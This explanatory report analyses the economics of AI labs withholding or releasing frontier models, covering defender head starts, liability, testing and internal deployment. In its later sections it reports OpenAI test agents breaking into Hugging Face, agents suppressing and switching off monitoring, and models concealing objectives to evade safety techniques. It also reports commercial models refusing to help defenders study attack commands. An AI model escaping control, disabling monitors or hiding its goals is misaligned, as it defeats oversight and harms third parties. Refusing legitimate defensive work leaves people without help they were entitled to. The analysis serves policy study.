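Patel argues that fear of a backlash over jobs may discourage companies from releasing models. DG Trésor cites a 2025 survey in which 62% of French people already thought that AI put jobs at risk. Amodei thinks hostility to data centres largely reflects broader economic anxiety about AI. This anxiety has grown even though the studies above find no clear fall in total employment, so a company could face a backlash well before its models cause large job losses.

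So far, this motive is Patel's prediction. Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview because of the risk of cyberattacks, and it put Fable 5 on sale two months later despite its chief executive's public warnings about jobs. The company has responded to the concern about jobs in ways that are easier for it to accept than giving up sales. Amodei says it helps customers find new sources of revenue that let them do more with their existing staff, and that it will put substantial money behind a policy framework on job displacement.

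Withholding a model to avoid a backlash would help the company more than it would help workers. People can easily blame a new product for layoffs announced a month after its release, but they are less likely to blame a model they have never seen when employers don't advertise jobs they otherwise would have. The company could therefore avoid much of the criticism while still selling work done by the model and giving employers reason to expect more automation.

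## Gains and losses to society

Jobs are only part of what the public gains or loses when a firm withholds a model. The firm's lost profit is a poor measure of the other effects, because customers get most of the value of a typical new technology.

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that US innovators captured about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations. Competition passed nearly all the rest on to customers. At that share, each dollar of profit a firm gives up means about $45 of total value lost (1 ÷ 0.022).

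A ratio that large can change whether release benefits society. In the invented example near the start, general release earned a firm $100 million a month, gave users $300 million and caused $600 million of damage, so release left society worse off. If the firm's $100 million were 2.2% of the total value, users would gain more than $4.4 billion a month, and release would be worthwhile despite the damage.

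The share could be smaller for AI, because rivals catch up within months and force prices down. It could also be larger, because few firms can afford to train a frontier model. But the main problem with applying the ratio to one withheld model is that most customers can buy something similar.

Suppose a developer could sell a business access to a new model for $200 a month. The model would do work worth $1,000 a month to the business, and serving it would cost the developer $50. If the business has no alternative, withholding the model costs the developer $150 a month and the business $800. Now suppose a rival sells a model that does the work almost as well, worth $950 to the business, at the same price and serving cost. The developer still loses $150, but the rival gains $150 and the business loses only $50. Society's loss falls from $950 to $50, which is less than the developer's $150 loss.

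### What AI is worth to its users

*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimated consumer surplus by asking American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a payment. Each person saw one randomly chosen offer between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share who refused at each price to estimate the average monthly value per user, then multiplied it by the number of users and by 12 to get an annual total.

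The average consumer surplus from generative AI was $124.50 per user per month in March 2026, up from $98 in July 2025. For 115 million users, that is $172 billion a year, compared with $116 billion in 2025. The estimate had reached $183 billion by July 2026, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier figure of $97 billion for 2024, when the main developers' US revenue from generative AI was about $7 billion.

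Users seem to keep most of the value. Consumers worldwide spent an estimated $14.2 billion on these tools in 2025. Even if Americans had spent all of it, sellers would have received only about 11% of the sum of that spending and the US surplus. That 11% is revenue rather than profit, so it is not directly comparable with Nordhaus's 2.2%. It also excludes sales to businesses, which matter more to a company such as Anthropic.

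The surplus is very unevenly spread. The median user would have given up AI for a month for about $11. About 12% turned down $500, and they account for nearly half of the estimated total even with their valuations capped at $500 a month. Some of these answers may be unreliable, since people did not necessarily expect to be paid. But the cap pulls the estimate down.

The larger difficulty in applying the survey to a withheld model is that it asked about losing every AI tool. The typical respondent used two, and the value of access did not differ significantly between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The average value per user fell slightly between March and July 2026, although Fable 5 came out in between. This is only weak evidence that a better model adds little, because three quarters of respondents in March had no paid subscription and probably few of them used Fable.

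If a new model would raise the $183 billion yearly surplus from AI by 2% (an invented figure), delaying it for three months would cost American consumers about $900 million, or half a percent of that surplus.

### A head start for defenders

None of these figures accounts for the harm that AI does to people who never use it. A hospital that never bought a model can still lose its records to an attacker who used that model to find a software flaw. But the software's developer could also have used the model to fix the flaw first. Two papers from July 2026 model how a release affects this contest between attackers and developers.

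*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a game between a lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first. It can release a new model to everyone at once, give it to the defender alone for a chosen number of weeks before releasing it, or keep it from both. Whoever lacks the new model uses the previous one.

The defender and the attacker then race over the same software flaws for 48 weeks, each attempting one step a week. The defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker must find the flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also find the flaw by studying the patch. Each week the attacker uses a working exploit, it does damage in proportion to the share of users who have not installed the patch. Patches take nine weeks to reach everyone, a figure based on industry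 data.

Landolt and colleagues assume that the attacker wants only to maximise damage and that each side can see the other's progress. They solve the race backwards from the last week to find each side's best strategy, and then choose the release policy that maximises:

*lab's payoff = defender's welfare − weekly cost of delay × weeks that attackers lack the model*

The chance of completing each step depends on the model a player has. Landolt and colleagues gave benchmark results to five GPT-5.1 personas, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, and had them estimate how often each step would succeed in a week. The estimated chance of writing an exploit rose from 14% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 26% with Mythos Preview, while the chance of writing a patch rose only from 24% to 31%.

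A step with a 26% weekly chance takes 3.8 weeks on average (1 ÷ 0.26). Adding up the steps for a single flaw, and ignoring the attacker's option of studying the patch, gives the following averages:

| Who has Mythos Preview | Defender ships a patch | Attacker has an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (both use Opus 4.6) | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Defender only | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

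Public release speeds up both the attacker and the defender, but it increases the defender's lag from 1.5 weeks to 3.1 weeks. If only the defender has the model, the defender finishes 1.5 weeks ahead of the attacker.

In the full game with two flaws, the lab also does best by giving the defender a head start, with access to Mythos Preview 24 weeks before anyone else. Compared with immediate public release, this cuts the frequency of attacks by about a fifth, from 0.34 to 0.27. It also raises the defender's welfare by 3.48 units, where one unit is the damage from a week's attack on an unpatched flaw.

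The case for some head start is stronger than the case for 24 weeks. When Landolt and colleagues varied the success rates to reflect disagreement among the personas, a head start was best in 95% of trials for Mythos Preview. But those trials modeled only one flaw, and the median best length was 12 weeks. The personas all ran on one model, so they may share errors.

The best length for a head start also depends on the weekly cost of delay, which Landolt and colleagues could not measure. They assumed 0.05 units, which is within the range where an intermediate length was best in an earlier test. Including the surplus that ordinary users lose would raise the cost and shorten the best head start.

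Anthropic gave its partners a nine-week head start in defending against attackers, from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the launch of Fable 5. The head start lasted longer if Fable 5's filters kept attackers from using its hacking abilities.

### Attackers who can find a substitute

*The Oracle's Gambit* assumes that attackers can get the new capability only from the lab's release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) allows for other sources. Sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised criminals, might steal a restricted model, distil it or use a foreign equivalent. Small defenders may have none of these options, so a restriction can delay them longer than it delays sophisticated attackers.

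Commey's model has a lab and three other groups: sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers who use whatever is easy to get, and a scattered population of defenders. If the lab restricts its model, sophisticated attackers and defenders each find a substitute after a random wait. The average wait is 1/*λ* years, where *λ* is the group's rate of finding one. Releasing the model immediately then adds this much to a group's expected capability *t* years later:

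*added capability = usefulness of the model × e^(−λt)*

In Commey's illustrative baseline, attackers wait an average of 12.6 months for a substitute for the restricted model, and defenders wait 17.1 months. After a year of restriction, the chance of still lacking a substitute is 39% for attackers and 50% for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it therefore adds more to defenders' capability than to attackers'. But release adds most to the capability of opportunistic attackers, who have hardly any other source, so a restriction delays them most.

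Restriction gives sophisticated attackers more time with the capability than defenders if, and only if, the attackers find substitutes faster. That alone does not make release the better policy, because release also arms the opportunists. In a simplified version of the model, Commey finds the point at which release overtakes restriction. Let *B* be all the other net benefits of release, as a share of the harm that sophisticated attackers would do if release gave them a capability they could never otherwise get. At a yearly discount rate *r*, Commey's condition can be written as:

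*attackers' average wait at which the policies are equal = B ÷ [r(1 − B)]*

Commey uses a discount rate of 35%. If *B* is one half, release is better when attackers would take less than 2.9 years on average to find a substitute. If *B* is one fifth, they would have to find one in less than about nine months on average. If release has no other net benefits, restriction is always better.

Commey also considers a head start for selected defenders. It works only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders do this at a rate *μ*, attackers find substitutes at a rate *λ* and the head start lasts *T* years, then:

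*chance of success = [μ ÷ (μ + λ)] × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)T)]*

At Commey's baseline rates, defenders need about five months on average to put protection in place. Anthropic's nine-week head start would have had a 33% chance of success, and the 24-week head start from *The Oracle's Gambit* would have had a 58% chance. Even an unlimited head start would succeed only 72% of the time, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first. If attackers needed only three months on average, that figure would fall to 38%.

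Finally, Commey compares four policies by their total benefits minus harms. Two of them involve publishing the model's weights immediately:

| Policy | Welfare in the baseline | Share of 2,048 tests in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Head start for defenders, then open weights with safeguards | −1.07 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.11 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.46 | 18.3% |
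| Open weights with few restrictions | −1.96 | 6.8% |

The two leading policies are almost tied in the baseline, and Commey chose the inputs to illustrate the argument rather than estimating them from data. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of tests with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones. These percentages depend on the ranges used and are not probabilities that a policy is right.

The comparison also fits Anthropic's choice imperfectly. Commey treats access through a developer's own servers as controlled access and assumes that it reaches few defenders. Fable 5 runs on such servers but is open to any customer. Anthropic can also withdraw it, which is impossible with published weights.

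Commey describes a case in which restrictions on AI models delayed a defender. In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI test with reduced safeguards broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face staff then used other models to study more than 17,000 recorded actions by the agents. Commercial models refused to examine the attack commands, so the staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open model they ran on their own machines. Hugging Face did not name the companies whose models refused, and nobody has measured how often defenders face such refusals.

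### What defenders did with Mythos

A head start protects people only if defenders use it to repair software. Large companies made quick progress on their own code. In its first Glasswing progress report, on 22 May, Anthropic said its roughly 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

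Repairs to open-source software have been much slower. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the first public count, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated it. The November count covers flaws found by all of Anthropic's models:

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
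| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog of flaws has tripled even though the share patched has doubled. The bottleneck is people rather than the model, because someone has to confirm each flaw, write a fix that breaks nothing else and release it. In open-source projects, that person is often a volunteer. Several maintainers said they were short of time, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

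Companies have patched flaws faster with a weaker, publicly available model. Customers of Claude Security, a tool for scanning and repairing code, used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the faster pace largely to companies fixing their own code. Having staff who can make repairs may therefore matter more to defenders than having the strongest model.

This weakens the case for a head start in *The Oracle's Gambit*, whose results depend heavily on how fast the defender writes and tests patches. If Mythos Preview speeds up only the defender's search for flaws, the defender takes 11.8 weeks to ship a patch instead of 10.2. An attacker with Opus 4.6 needs 11.7 weeks, so the defender's lead disappears. Keeping Mythos Preview from attackers would still help, because they would need only 7.1 weeks with it.

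#### Disputed counts

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. Anthropic said it was withholding details so that attackers could not use them before users had installed the patches. It also said its count misses some fixes that maintainers release unannounced.

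Anthropic later published more of its records, but they were inconsistent. About five months into the programme, Garrity (2026) found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, while its detailed ledger listed 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. If the partners relied on Claude's ratings, their count of 10,000 serious flaws may be similarly overstated.

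Most of the reported flaws seem to be real. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the 6,376 they had reviewed by November. But a real flaw may be minor, hard for an attacker to reach, or already known to the maintainer.

#### How much Mythos added

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding flaws from exploiting them. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

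The gain in finding flaws is less clear. In April, 21 large organisations published 142% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, and in May they published 262% more. But these organisations were also spending far more on the search, partly with Anthropic's free credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw in curl, a heavily tested program for transferring data, after other AI tools had already examined the code. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage lies more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter, which saves people time.

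Epoch AI's review provides a stronger case for withholding the ability to write exploits than for withholding help with finding flaws. Landolt and colleagues likewise estimate that Mythos Preview improves exploit writing much more than discovery or patching. A lab could therefore withhold much of the new dangerous capability while letting every defender search for flaws with an ordinary model. The division is imperfect because defenders also write exploits to check whether a flaw is real.

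Substitutes limited the benefit of withholding Mythos Preview, as Commey's model would predict. GPT-5.5 performed about as well as an early version of Mythos Preview, though Epoch AI found the version Anthropic gave its partners much stronger at writing exploits. Other defenders also found some of the same flaws. VulnCheck notes that the security firm AISLE discovered a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and provided a fix well before Anthropic reported the flaw.

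These counts measure flaws found and patched, while both models are about damage prevented. One patch to software that billions of people use could prevent more damage than hundreds of patches elsewhere. Estimating the damage prevented would require knowing which flaws attackers would have found and used if defenders had not had the head start.

### Who benefits from early access

Early access to a security model benefits more people than those who have it. When Mozilla uses the model to repair Firefox, everyone who installs the update is safer. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website.

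People who install updates late can lose from someone else's early access. A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and anyone who has not installed it remains exposed. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, when patches spread slowly and there are two flaws, attackers get up to 54% of their exploits by studying patches. A large company with a security team can update within days, while a small hospital or town council may take months.

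The choice of partners also determines whose problems get attention first. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* described the initial programme as starting with major technology companies. That choice probably protected more people than starting with the same number of small organisations would have, because nearly everyone uses those companies' software. But specialised software used only by water companies could remain unsafe until someone who understands it gets access. Anthropic's June expansion into water, power and healthcare partly addressed this problem.

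### Concentration of economic power

A lab that withholds a model and sells the work the model does could keep most of the value that usually goes to customers. Suppose agencies charge $1 billion a year for a certain kind of translation, which costs them the same amount to produce, and a new model can do all of it for $100 million.

If the lab sells the model to every agency at a $50 million profit, competition between the agencies lowers the price of translation to about $150 million, and customers gain $850 million. If the lab instead keeps the model and offers translations for $950 million, it takes the whole market and earns $850 million, while customers gain only $50 million. If customers buy the same amount of translation in both cases, the total gain is $900 million either way, but the lab's share rises from 6% to 94%. Withholding the model also reduces the total gain, because some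 customers would have bought more translation at the lower price.

This outcome depends on no other lab having the same capability. If two labs had the same withheld capability and competed for customers, they would undercut each other until the price approached $100 million. The risk of concentrated economic power therefore depends more on one lab's lead over the others than on the labs' shared lead over the public. A few labs could still keep prices high if they served different markets or avoided competing on price.

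A withheld model could also give a lab power that does not come from sales. Customers may be reluctant to criticise a supplier that can deny them early access. The lab may also hold private knowledge. By November, Anthropic's models had flagged 28,365 possible flaws in open-source software that outside firms had not reviewed and maintainers had not been told about. Many are probably minor or mistaken, but the list would be valuable to an attacker or a government. If research gains compound, a lab could also turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

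Commey argues that labs may restrict models more than is good for society, because restriction protects their subscription income, their control over customers and their access to usage data. The lab keeps these benefits even if the restriction improves nobody's security, while the defenders it excludes bear much of the losses. But if misuse harms other people rather than the lab, the lab can also release too much, for example to make its model an industry standard or undercut a rival's product.

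General release doesn't necessarily spread power widely either. A business that rents a model from a lab depends on the lab's prices and rules, and the lab or a government can cut off its access, as Anthropic's customers learned in June. Open weights remove that dependence, but the strongest open models need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3's developer recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, which few small organisations can afford.

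Sales figures so far show little sign that withheld models have made any lab dominant, since rivals still quickly take market share from each frontier model. But these figures cover only the models that labs sell, and a lab could be far ahead in private while its public products face strong competition. Regulators who look only at prices and market shares would not notice the lead until the lab began to use it in other markets.

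## How firms weigh returns against the risks of release

A firm that has finished training a model can release it now, wait and test it, or never release it. The best choice depends on what the model would earn, how likely it is to cause harm, how much of that harm the firm would pay for, and what the tests can show.

An invented example, with all amounts in millions of dollars, puts these together. Releasing a model now would earn a firm 100, but there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case its release would cause 1,500 of harm. If the firm had to pay for all of the harm:

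*value of releasing now = 100 − 10% × 1,500 = −50*

If the firm has no other use for the model, never releasing it is worth zero, which is better than −50. Waiting is better still. A three-month delay cuts the profit to 80, a loss within the range of the earlier estimates for a delay of that length. But testing shows whether the model is dangerous, and the firm then releases it only if it is safe:

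*value of waiting = 90% × 80 = 72*

### The value of deciding later

If the firm had to decide today, it would never release the model and would earn nothing. The chance to decide later is therefore worth 72, which economists call its option value.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business investment in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their examples, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one item a year. The item sells for $200 now, and from next year its price will be either $300 or $100 for ever, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has an expected profit of $600, so a simple comparison of costs and returns favours building. But waiting a year, and building only if the price rises, is worth $773. The firm should wait because it can't get its money back if it builds now and the price falls.

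The harder a release is to undo, the more the firm gains by waiting. If it could withdraw a dangerous model fast enough to limit the harm to 150, and earned nothing from the model in that case, releasing now would be worth 90 − 15 = 75, more than the 72 from waiting. The firm would learn about the danger from the release itself, so it would have no reason to delay.

A firm can reverse a release only partly, if at all. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for every customer in June 2026, which would have stopped any further misuse. But it could not take back the answers customers already had, including any that an attacker had turned into a working exploit. No developer can withdraw published weights. Restricted release lets a firm learn from real use while only a few vetted customers can do damage.

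### Harm that the firm would not pay for

Firms seldom pay for all the harm their products cause. Victims of a cyberattack may be unable to prove which model the attacker used, and a company can't pay out more than it has. If the firm in the example expects to pay for only 200 of the 1,500, releasing now is worth 100 − 20 = 80 to it. That is more than the 72 from waiting, so it releases the model untested and leaves other people with an expected loss of 130.

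In general, the firm waits if:

*chance of danger × harm the firm would pay for > profit now − (chance of safety × profit later)*

The right-hand side is 100 − 72 = 28, so the firm waits only if it expects to pay for more than 280, or about 19%, of the harm.

Limited liability further weakens a firm's incentive to account for the largest risks. Shareholders can lose only what they invested. A firm that could pay at most 200 would release the model just as readily if the possible harm were 15,000 instead of 1,500.

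AI companies describe some harms that they could not pay for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over much of the internet's computing power and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand. It also warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, and no payment could make up for those.

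A high valuation, by contrast, gives a firm a reason for caution. If a disaster cut the value of a trillion-dollar company by 5%, its shareholders would lose $50 billion even if the company paid the victims nothing. Those losses count in the firm's decision just as damages do, so a company with a lot of future business to protect may be more careful than its legal liability alone would make it.

### Rivals who may not wait

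A rival may reach the market while the firm is testing. If this has probability *q* and would halve the firm's profit, then:

*value of waiting = 72 × (1 − q ÷ 2)*

Immediate release is worth 50 to a firm that would pay for 500 of the harm. The firm waits unless it thinks a rival is more than about 61% likely to arrive first. A firm that would pay for all of the harm waits even if a rival is certain to arrive first, because waiting is then worth 36 and immediate release is worth −50.

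Now take two firms that would each pay for 500, and assume that only a firm that launches second loses profit. If both wait, each can expect 72. If one releases its model at once, it gets 50. The other would get only 36 by waiting, so it releases too. Both firms do best if both wait, but each will wait only if it is at least 39% sure that the other will.

On these numbers, a firm releases regardless of what its rivals do if it would pay for less than 280, and always waits if it would pay for more than 640. Rivals' behaviour, or an agreement between firms, can change the outcome only between those two figures.

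#### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic's public position resembles that of a firm in the middle range. In September 2023 it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for developing increasingly dangerous models. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, that policy "implicitly" required Anthropic to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. The new version has a roadmap of nonbinding goals, regular risk reports, outside review in some cases, and some safeguards that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry.

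Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". The policy's reasoning is that if one company pauses alone, developers with weaker protections will take the lead. GovAI, a research group on AI governance, largely agreed, and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protections. It also warned that companies that had copied the original policy might now weaken theirs.

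*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* puts more weight on investors. Anthropic loosened the policy as its valuation rose, and PitchBook's valuation of the company assumed revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, which a long pause would put out of reach. Competition intensified over the same years, so the timing doesn't show which pressure mattered more. But Anthropic's concern about rivals predates most of the rise in its valuation. The first version of the policy, written when the company was worth about $4 billion, already let it revise its commitments if other developers did not match them.

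Anthropic warns in its prospectus that delaying or limiting models may slow the company. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety. On his reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company regardless of what its rivals do, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too.

Anthropic has since made one sizeable exception. It delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. No incident forced the delay, which was mainly to secure the model's weights against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

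Firms that want to delay releases together face a legal obstacle because competition law restricts agreements between rivals about when to sell their products. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. OpenAI also wants governments to "shift incentives" alongside collective action by the labs, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

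### What testing can show

Waiting is worth little if the tests are poor. Suppose the firm's tests miss half of all dangerous models. It then releases the model in 95% of cases, and in 5% of cases it releases a dangerous one. If it pays for all of the harm:

*value of waiting = 95% × 80 − 5% × 1,500 = 1*

The table compares this with a perfect test. Never releasing the model is worth zero in every row.

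| Harm the firm would pay for | Release now | Wait, perfect test | Wait, test misses half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 72 | 66 |
| 500 | 50 | 72 | 51 |
| 1,500 (all) | −50 | 72 | 1 |

A firm that would have to pay for all the harm its model causes should never release it unless its safety test catches at least 49% of dangerous models. If the firm would have to pay for only 500 of that harm, the same test removes nearly all of its reason to wait.

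Nobody has published the rate at which real tests miss dangerous models, and it may be rising. Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic says its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline as a result". Additional months of testing would then yield less information, and never releasing a model would become a more serious option.

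#### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI uses thresholds instead of an explicit comparison of profit and harm. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with a High level of a dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A group of company leaders recommends which safeguards to require, top management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. The framework leaves room for commercial judgement because someone has to decide what counts as sufficient.

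OpenAI can release even a model rated Critical, the highest level. In September 2026, it gave its Astra model that rating for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step direction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* treats the rating as a reason for stronger safeguards, and Astra went on sale.

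Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. Requiring a safety case is a higher standard of proof than stopping only when a test finds danger, because a firm without a convincing argument for safety will hold its model back even if tests find nothing. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

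In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's controls in three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI reviews a model before letting staff use it and again before releasing it. In the example, this is like paying for two smaller tests, with a chance to stop after each.

### Whether profit wins

Some critics expect commercial pressure to override these policies. Several employees of frontier companies told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants governments to be able to block releases. He sees "many huge problems" with such a power but considers it better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits in the public interest (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

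In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei replies that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He also argues that competition can improve safety, because candidates who join Anthropic for some responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that this happens but says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes doesn't.

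Outsiders can't easily infer a company's priorities from when it releases a model. The company may delay because it expects to pay for enough of the harm to make waiting more profitable, or release early because it has good tests. Better evidence of its priorities would be a case in which it held back a model even though it would probably have made more money by releasing it. Mythos Preview may be such a case, but restricting it also brought publicity, and chips were scarce at the time.

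Caution can also be good for business if customers see it. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* contrasts two cases involving Anthropic. The company lost a $200 million Pentagon contract after refusing to allow some military uses of Claude. The dispute got wide coverage, and Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. By contrast, investors had shown no sign of noticing when the ratings group SaferAI lowered its score for Anthropic's risk management. Fast-growing sales explain the higher valuation better than the dispute does. Still, customers can probably reward a public refusal more easily than a careful decision during training.

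Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced a six-week delay, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. But Amodei also called for laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals, and we can't tell from one morning's trading how much of the rise was due to the delay.

### Danger inside the company

A model can do harm even while the firm holds it back, although the example has so far assumed otherwise. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to California's legal complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents attacked the platform for roughly two and a half days. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. Hugging Face believes the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. It found that they had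 reached five customer datasets.

OpenAI was testing these models with reduced safeguards to see the full extent of their hacking abilities, which made the test itself dangerous. Keeping more of the safeguards on would have been safer, but OpenAI would have learned less.

Suppose that a dangerous model has a one in five chance of causing its full harm in each quarter that the firm runs it internally. For a firm that pays for all the harm, this adds an expected loss of 30 to a three-month wait, which reduces the value of waiting from 72 to 42. Never releasing the model can also lead to a loss. If the firm keeps using it internally for a year, the chance that a dangerous model causes the harm is 59%, and the expected loss is 89. That is worse than the 50 it would lose by releasing the model now, unless the internal work is worth at least 39. To avoid the risk, the firm would have to stop running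 the model and keep its weights secure.

The one-in-five figure is invented, but the incidents are not rare. According to the complaint, OpenAI told California's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing and had publicly disclosed 27 of these cases. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. These counts can't be turned into a probability of disaster, because most of the incidents may have been minor. Amodei called the economic damage at Hugging Face minimal.

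Withholding a model prevents misuse by customers, but it can remove protections against other risks. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that companies often internally use "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models write much of its code and increasingly do its safety research. A misaligned model could undermine that research or introduce weaknesses into the training of its successors, even if no customer ever used it.

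OpenAI has since tightened its controls. It now trains frontier models offline and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has got online, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). It can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is very fast compared with a two-and-a-half-day attack, but it excludes the time before the order is given. California alleges that OpenAI ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. OpenAI also reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

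The 2025 *Preparedness Framework* anticipated danger during development, and it requires safeguards for a model at the Critical level even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. This protects people only if OpenAI recognises in time that a model has reached that level, and the company put no model there until September 2026, two months after the attack.

### How the law changes the sums

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents on 16 November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, claims that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, broke unfair competition law and created a public nuisance. He blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published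 a detailed technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards.

The fines could be trivial. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both, the fines would total $400,000. They would reach $1 billion only if the court counted 200,000 such violations, which would require counting something far more numerous than incidents, such as misled customers.

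California also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and this could matter more. In the example, a firm that would pay for 200 of the harm prefers to release now. If it also had to give up its profit of 100 whenever the harm occurred, releasing now would be worth 90% × 100 − 10% × 200 = 70, so it would wait.

The suit concerns models under test, so it raises the legal risk of being careless with a model that is held back. At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over alleged harm to children and adults from ChatGPT, a released product. A company that can be held liable whether it releases a model or keeps it for internal use has less legal reason to prefer one over the other, and more reason to make the model safe.

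#### Rules that depend on release

Other laws still treat the two cases differently. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of sales, the largest fine would be about $2 billion, or eleven days' revenue, but losing access to the European market could cost far more.

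The EU's power over a model that nobody outside the company uses is less clear. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds that the AI Act exempts research before a model goes on the market but covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use". Companies owe detailed assessments of a model's capabilities only when they release it. If the research exemption covers most internal work, a company can avoid many of its duties by not selling the model, no matter how it uses the model internally.

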